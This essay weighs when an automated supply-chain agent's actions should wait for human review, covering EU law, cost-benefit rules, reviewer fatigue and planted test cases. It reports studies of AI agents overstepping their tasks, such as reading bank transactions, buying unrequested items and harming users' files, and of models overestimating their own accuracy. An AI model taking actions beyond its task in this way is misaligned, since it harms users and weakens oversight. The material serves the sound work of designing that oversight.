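Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, monitors their performance, or makes decisions about their terms of work or dismissal. That describes much of the software that manages drivers and warehouse staff. The annex also covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, according to INNOQ's *Annex III*. It doesn't list stock ordering, freight pricing or payments to suppliers.

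For the distributor, the likely position is as follows. The last column assumes that the software counts as AI.

| What the software does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders replacement yoghurt | No | No |
| Deducts a late fee from a haulage company | No, since it protects people and not companies | No |
| Bars a self-employed driver from all further jobs | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Yes |
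| Assigns warehouse tasks by each worker's past speed | Only if the effect on the worker is significant | Yes |

Borderline cases will depend on the Commission's guidelines. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that, under the draft, routine operational tools with little impact can fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules would still cover any tool that materially affects workers' rights or prospects, and any Annex III system that profiles individuals.

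Human review has different legal effects under the GDPR and the AI Act. Meaningful review takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Under the draft guidelines, recruitment software that shapes who gets a job remains high-risk even if a person makes the final choice, so a company can't expect to avoid Article 14 of the AI Act merely by adding an approval step.

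The AI Act also generally excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A European system built like Robodebt, with no machine learning, might therefore not be covered by Article 14, although Article 22 could still apply to the debts it raised.

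## Which actions should wait for a person, and how the review should work

Reviewing all 20,000 of the distributor's daily actions would take 1,000 hours a day at three minutes each, so the company has to choose which actions wait for a person. It can choose by comparing the money a review is likely to save with what the review costs.

### When a review pays for itself

An action should wait if:

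Chance the input is false × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose the distributor's reviewers catch 60% of false records. A review costs €2 in wages. Holding an action costs another €5 on average, because some orders miss a deadline and some trucks wait at the gate. A review then has to save more than €7, and for an ordinary action it saves far less:

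0.001 × 0.6 × €400 = €0.24

If the distributor's detector has flagged the record, the chance that it is false rises to 19 in 419, or 4.5%. The table also includes that case and a large order that no detector has screened.

| Action | Chance the input is false | Possible loss | Saving at a 60% catch rate | Saving at a 10% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 0.1% | €400 | €0.24 | €0.04 |
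| Flagged action | 4.5% | €400 | about €11 | about €2 |
| Large order | 0.1% | €40,000 | €24 | €4 |

At a 60% catch rate, the flagged action and the large order should both wait for review. If approval fatigue cuts the catch rate to 10%, neither review is worth its cost. The break-even catch rate is about 39% for the flagged action and 17.5% for the large order. Only one in 19,581 of the actions a detector doesn't flag rests on a false record, so reviewing a €40,000 order that has passed the detector saves just €1.23 on average.

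The company can use the same rule to set its approval thresholds. At a 60% catch rate, an unscreened action should wait for approval if it could lose the company more than about €11,700, and a flagged action should wait if it could lose more than about €260. The €6,000 replacement order for the yoghurt on truck 418 would normally go ahead. But if this carrier's delay messages were false twice as often as the average record, the order should wait.

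*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version for an AI agent whose reviewer never makes mistakes. The agent should act only if its confidence is above 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). With the distributor's numbers, that is 1 − 7/400, or about 98%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a fallible reviewer. When no further work remains, the agent should ask if its chance of being right is lower than the reviewer's chance − (cost of asking / cost of an error). An agent that is right 99% of the time therefore gains nothing by consulting a supervisor who is right 95% of the time.

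Agents don't reliably apply such a rule by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded whether it acted or asked. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask at an accuracy of only 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

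GPT-5-mini made the correct choice 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as asking and was given more time to reason. A small Qwen model trained to do the calculation chose correctly almost every time, but its score fell to about 84% when it no longer received an accuracy figure and made one up. Newer models may do better, but it is safer for a company to run the calculation in ordinary software, using error rates from its own records.

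### The cost of refusing good actions

Reviewers also turn down orders that were perfectly sound. The right side of the rule therefore needs another term:

Chance the input is true × chance the reviewer refuses it × cost of the refusal

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1% of the needed ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

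The 60% in the distributor's example comes from this result and is probably optimistic. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unwanted, compared with one in 1,000 at the distributor, and people miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare. Yan's participants could also recognise an unwanted action by comparing it with the task, whereas nobody can tell from a screen whether truck 418 has broken down.

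If the distributor's reviewers refused 6% of good actions, as Yan's did, the review of flagged actions would lose money once a mistaken refusal cost more than about €68:

€10.88 − €7 = €3.88 left over per review

€3.88 / (0.955 × 0.06) = about €68

Refusing yoghurt that the supermarkets need could easily cost more than that. The company can reduce this cost by phoning the driver before refusing, and cancelling the order only if the call confirms the doubt.

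### Reversibility, accumulation and fraud

The "loss avoided" in the rule is only the loss that the company couldn't recover later. If the distributor would discover 80% of mistaken orders in time to cancel them for free, reviewing a €40,000 order protects €8,000 on average, and the review's expected saving drops from €24 to €4.80.

Whether an action is truly reversible is harder to judge than it seems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can undo them. An exact undo has to meet three conditions:

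1. The company has a full record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever took the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A replacement order fails the third condition as soon as the supplier reads it. Cancelling it may limit the cost, but the supplier may already have turned away another customer. Waghmare and Sufi separate actions like this, which can be undone except for a limited difference, from actions that can be undone exactly. They treat any unfamiliar action as irreversible until someone has classified it.

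Their experiments also show that undoing an action can do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had added since. Similarly, if the distributor restored last night's stock records after a bad update, it could lose the records of the morning's deliveries. People can also disagree about how to classify an action. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft list, and 67 were stricter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

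The rule applies to one action at a time, so it can miss losses that accumulate. Changing a supplier's bank account moves no money itself, but if the distributor pays that supplier €4,000 a week and would take ten weeks to notice a fraud, the change puts €40,000 at risk and should wait for a person.

European payment law also limits how far small payments can add up before a check, though its check is of a different kind and confirms the customer's identity by two independent means. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip this check for an online payment of up to €30, until payments since the last check exceed both €100 in total and five in number. The bank must also check the customer when they add someone to a list of trusted payees, but it can skip the check for later payments to that payee. The distributor could likewise focus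 its reviews on changes to its supplier file.

For larger payments, the exempt amount depends partly on the bank's measured fraud rate, which has to include the payments that skipped the check. A company that measures errors only among reviewed actions would not have an equivalent error rate. Each day, the distributor could audit 50 unreviewed actions that have already taken effect. This would cost €100 a day in wages and delay nothing, and at the usual error rate the sample would include one false record about every 20 days.

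Using a single error rate for all actions also underestimates the risk to valuable ones, because criminals prefer to target them. If 0.5% of the distributor's €40,000 orders rested on false records, each review would save €120 on average, or €20 even if a tired reviewer caught only 10% of the false orders. Fraudsters who learn the approval threshold can stay just below it, which is another reason to audit some smaller actions at random.

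### Stopping trains because of a fake photograph

In early December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A photograph that appeared to show severe damage to Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge, which carries a railway, then spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was intact, and the picture was a suspected AI fake. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 32 passenger and freight services ran late.

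The decision rule supports stopping the trains. Suppose, for illustration, that the stoppage cost £50,000, that a train on a broken bridge would cause £100 million of harm, and that an inspection would certainly find the damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of real damage is above:

£50,000 / £100 million = 1 in 2,000

When a photograph of a broken bridge circulates just after an earthquake, a manager can't be very sure whether the bridge is damaged until someone checks it.

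In the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), the minister Lord Hendy told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. Its response teams can slow or stop trains and send staff to look, while other employees compare the report with drivers' accounts, cameras and sensors on the structure. Checking during the response can shorten a stoppage and so reduce its cost. If staff could settle the question by camera in 15 minutes, the stoppage would cost about a sixth as much, and stopping would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 in 12,000.

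It's a strong precedent for stopping first when lives are at stake, but a weaker one for ordinary business. Anyone with an image generator can now send a railway another fake. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, asks who should pay when such pictures cause a shutdown. If the distributor froze all its orders whenever a message looked doubtful, supermarkets would run out of food, and a prankster could cause this with a few emails.

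A better default is to take the step that keeps the most options open while someone checks. The distributor could hold the 10:00 dock slot for truck 418 and ask the second supplier to reserve a load without buying it. Both would cost something, but much less than an unneeded truckload of yoghurt or an empty shelf. If the supplier won't reserve a load without payment, the company has to compare the two possible losses, as the railway did.

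### What the reviewer sees and has to answer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the overseer, and they collect remedies from research on automation. Their paper is a position paper with no trials of its own, and the evidence for individual remedies varies.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, because people who see the advice first tend to lean towards it. For truck 418, the reviewer would first see the carrier's message, the tracker's position and the dock camera, and record whether they think the truck is late. The screen would then show the proposed order. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the machine. The method also helps only if some of the evidence comes from an independent source.

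The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a technical command that didn't reveal its effect. A distributor's clerk should therefore see "buys €6,000 of yoghurt, no refund after 12:00" rather than an order code.

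Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers at high-stakes moments to give a reason, such as the assumption their approval rests on. Tired reviewers may just type "looks fine". A narrower question, such as who confirmed the delay and when, is harder to answer without checking, and someone can verify the answer later.

An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. Under European payment rules, a customer's approval of an online payment applies only to a specific amount and payee, and changing either cancels it. Without a similar rule, the distributor's engine could order 40 pallets after a reviewer approved 20.

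### Planting false cases

To measure what share of false records its reviewers catch, a company needs to know which records are false. The simplest way is to plant some. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range from 46% to 74%. At ten planted cases a day, the distributor would have 50 in a five-day working week. The software must block a planted order even if the reviewer approves it.

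Planted cases may also improve reviewers' performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. In the real task, only 10% of the screens contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T and showed the students the correct answer after each of these. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

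However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, how much they improved at finding each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted screens. Planting orders from carriers with misspelt names may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a false delay reported by a familiar carrier.

Airports have used this method for years, with software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the method and that airports also use the results to identify weak screeners. But some of the images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

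*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people examine each scan. But a second reviewer would double the distributor's €2 in wages and add little if both people read the same false record. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets made people more willing to report a target. If that happens at the distributor, reviewers will refuse more good orders as well as more false ones, so the company should measure both.

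*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. A large gap suggests that reviewers can recognise false records but are working too fast. Mitchell and colleagues propose a break, a change of task or retraining after missed cases. They warn that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees' performance. They also warn that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

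### Workload, rotation and practice

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, but the code may also have improved.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one after that. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The simulation shows that if people tire in this way, extra reviews can make a system less safe, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue with harmless requests. Turan chose how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation doesn't show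 how fast real people do.

Medical experts do not always follow this pattern. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, people who read mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. The paper's possible explanations include varied images, motivated readers and the freedom to take as long as they needed on each scan. Letting reviewers set their own pace may therefore matter more than limiting the number of reviews. Reviewers cannot set their own pace under a quota of 400 orders an hour.

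One person at the distributor can review 160 actions in eight hours, at three minutes each, but the detector raises 419 alerts. If the company won't hire two more reviewers, it should rank the alerts by the chance that the information is false times the possible loss, and send only the top 160 to the reviewer. It can also group alerts that stem from the same message. For example, the message about truck 418 causes four actions, and a single call to the driver settles all four.

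Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between reviewing and other work. They offer no trial showing how often to rotate staff or how much rotation helps. The company would also have to train more people for each job.

Both they and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that people keep their skills. The distributor's dispatchers could plan ten replacement loads a day without seeing the engine's proposal. If each load takes ten minutes, this would cost about €67 a day in wages. Their plans would also provide a comparison with the engine's, as long as the dispatchers don't rely on the same false record.

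These measures won't help much if reviewers are worse off when they refuse approval. Mitchell and colleagues advise companies to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to bar people from approving actions they benefit from. For example, a purchasing manager who receives a bonus for keeping shelves full is a poor choice to review replacement orders.

### When nobody answers

A request can arrive at night, or while the only reviewer is on the phone. The company has to decide beforehand what happens then, because an engine that waits forever has in effect refused. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a postponed action can time out into a rollback, in which the software returns to an earlier state and tries to compensate for any steps already taken. For the distributor, different actions call for different defaults:

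| Action | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Telling supermarkets about a delay | Send the notice, marked as unconfirmed |
| Ordering replacement yoghurt | Reserve a load, or order only enough for one day |
| Deducting a late fee | Pay in full and claim the fee later |
| Changing a supplier's bank account | Keep the old account and hold payments |

The system should never approve a new bank account or an unusual payment just because no reviewer has responded. Otherwise, a criminal could get a fraudulent request approved by sending it the evening before a holiday, when reviewers are away.

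British banks have a legal deadline for reviewing suspicious payments. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived a customer can delay the customer's payment by up to four business days. The delay may last no longer than the investigation needs, and the bank must compensate the customer for any resulting interest and charges. If the suspicion is still unresolved at the deadline, the bank can refuse the payment only under its ordinary conditions for doing so. The deadline and the compensation give the bank a reason to investigate promptly. A company could create a similar incentive by charging the cost of delays to the department that reviews the held actions.

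People outside the company should be able to object too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving each action an identifier, so that an affected person can challenge it without access to the company's software. The carrier of truck 418 could then dispute its late fee and provide the gate receipt, which the distributor's reviewer may never have seen.

### What managers would delegate and what lawyers advise

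No executives in an August 2025 survey wanted to give an AI agent full autonomy in transport, according to Talking Logistics' *Can We Really Trust and Control AI?*. Of the respondents, 65% wanted people to approve only the exceptions, and 35% wanted people to evaluate every proposal. They work in manufacturing, retail and distribution, and belong to a research community called Indago. The article gives no sample size, so the percentages may be based on few answers.

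However, MH&L's *Autonomous Agents to Transform Transportation Management* (2025) reports that 61% of respondents to a survey for the software company Manhattan Associates expected agents to achieve goals with minimal human oversight. The survey covered 1,450 senior decision makers, according to Chain Store Age. The two results are compatible, because the earlier question was about what managers would be comfortable with and this one was about what they expected the technology to do.

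Jason Traff of Shipwell expects companies to automate demand planning, truckload scheduling, freight bill auditing and cost analysis first, S&P Global reports. Under the decision rule, auditing bills is a sensible choice because an error does little harm until someone pays. Demand planning deserves more caution because hundreds of later orders may depend on a forecast, even though making the forecast spends no money.

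In *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, the American law firm Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to set thresholds above which an agent must ask a person. The thresholds cover order value, order volume and route changes, and the manufacturer writes them into its contract with the software vendor. In one of the firm's scenarios, which closely resembles the late yoghurt truck, an agent mistakes a gap in the data for a delay and pays for air freight, and then the original shipment arrives on time.

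Vendor contracts commonly cap liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude indirect losses such as halted production. If the distributor paid €50,000 a year for its engine, a one-year cap would cover less than 4% of the €1.33 million loss from the corrupted product table. Foley also recommends higher caps, a working manual override, and an agreement on who pays if the override is unavailable. The vendor should provide decision logs, and the contract should say who is responsible for data quality.

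A threshold based only on price does not account for the chance that the input is false. With the distributor's numbers, a flagged €400 action deserves a review more than an unflagged €10,000 one. The contract should therefore allow thresholds for suspicious inputs as well as for large sums, and let the company adjust them without the vendor's consent when its measured catch rate changes.

### Is human approval worth having?

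Steve Tidwell, who manages threats in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that human approval is an illusion at machine speed. A person can't audit thousands of data points a second, so approval becomes a rubber stamp that adds delay and false confidence. A better screen wouldn't help the distributor's clerk, who has nine seconds per order, and having an approval step may persuade managers that they don't need action limits. Tidwell recommends that people audit the rules that govern agents and leave individual transactions to the software.

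This argument is convincing for routine actions, but the article offers no measurements, and its own scheme still relies on human approval. A person must approve every recommendation from a new agent, and a supervisor must confirm any unusual request the agent makes later. So Tidwell also expects people to judge a small number of cases well.

Mitchell and colleagues take the second position, that approval can work if companies design it around the reviewer. The best evidence for this is that the known failures had specific causes. Robodebt took away the employers' wage details, and the clerk's quota takes away the time to check. Network Rail's staff had time and authority, could inspect the bridge, and reached the right answer in 90 minutes. People who read mammograms can also stay attentive when they control the pace.

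Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would not be enough, because explanations can be wrong and can themselves sway the reader. They therefore also want changes to workload and incentives. The main weakness of their case is that most of the evidence comes from studies using letters on a screen, luggage and medical scans, whereas a false delivery record may contain no sign of the error that a more attentive person could see.

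The third position is that capable agents with firm limits do better than people. Yan's experiment directly supports this. For a second group of 44 people, the model Claude Sonnet 5 screened the same 18 actions, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven unwanted actions, and the participants approved 46% of the unwanted ones. Software that refused all ten would have blocked all seven.

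It would also have blocked three of the 11 needed actions, so human review did add something. The requests described the actions in the same neutral words as for the first group, and a clear warning might have helped. A third group wrote rules for the assistant in advance. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions that the assistant referred to them. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

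Agents with a budget cap have also spent less than student teams in a supply chain game, and unlike people they don't get bored. But Yan's model only had to compare an action with a task. When a record is false, an agent without an independent source can't detect that any better than the clerk can, and an action limit only reduces the loss.

Limits and automatic checks are the only practical protection for most of the distributor's 20,000 daily actions. Human review is worth its cost for perhaps one or two hundred of them, provided the reviewers can consult evidence the engine lacks. How well the reviewers would do over a year is unknown.

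A company could find out with an experiment. It would assign similar actions at random to three arrangements: approval of everything, approval of selected actions with the design described here, and an agent with limits but no approval. All three would receive the same planted false records for at least six months, long enough for habits to form. The three positions predict different results:

| Position | Expected result |
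|---|---|
| Approval is illusory at machine speed | The catch rate collapses as volume rises, however good the design |
| Approval works if designed around the reviewer | Selective review keeps its catch rate after six months |
| Capable agents with limits do better | Total costs are lowest without approval |

The company would need about 385 planted cases for each arrangement, or roughly three per working day, to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%. Comparing total costs would take longer because they depend on rare large losses. The company would also have to include good orders that reviewers refused and the hours trucks spent waiting.
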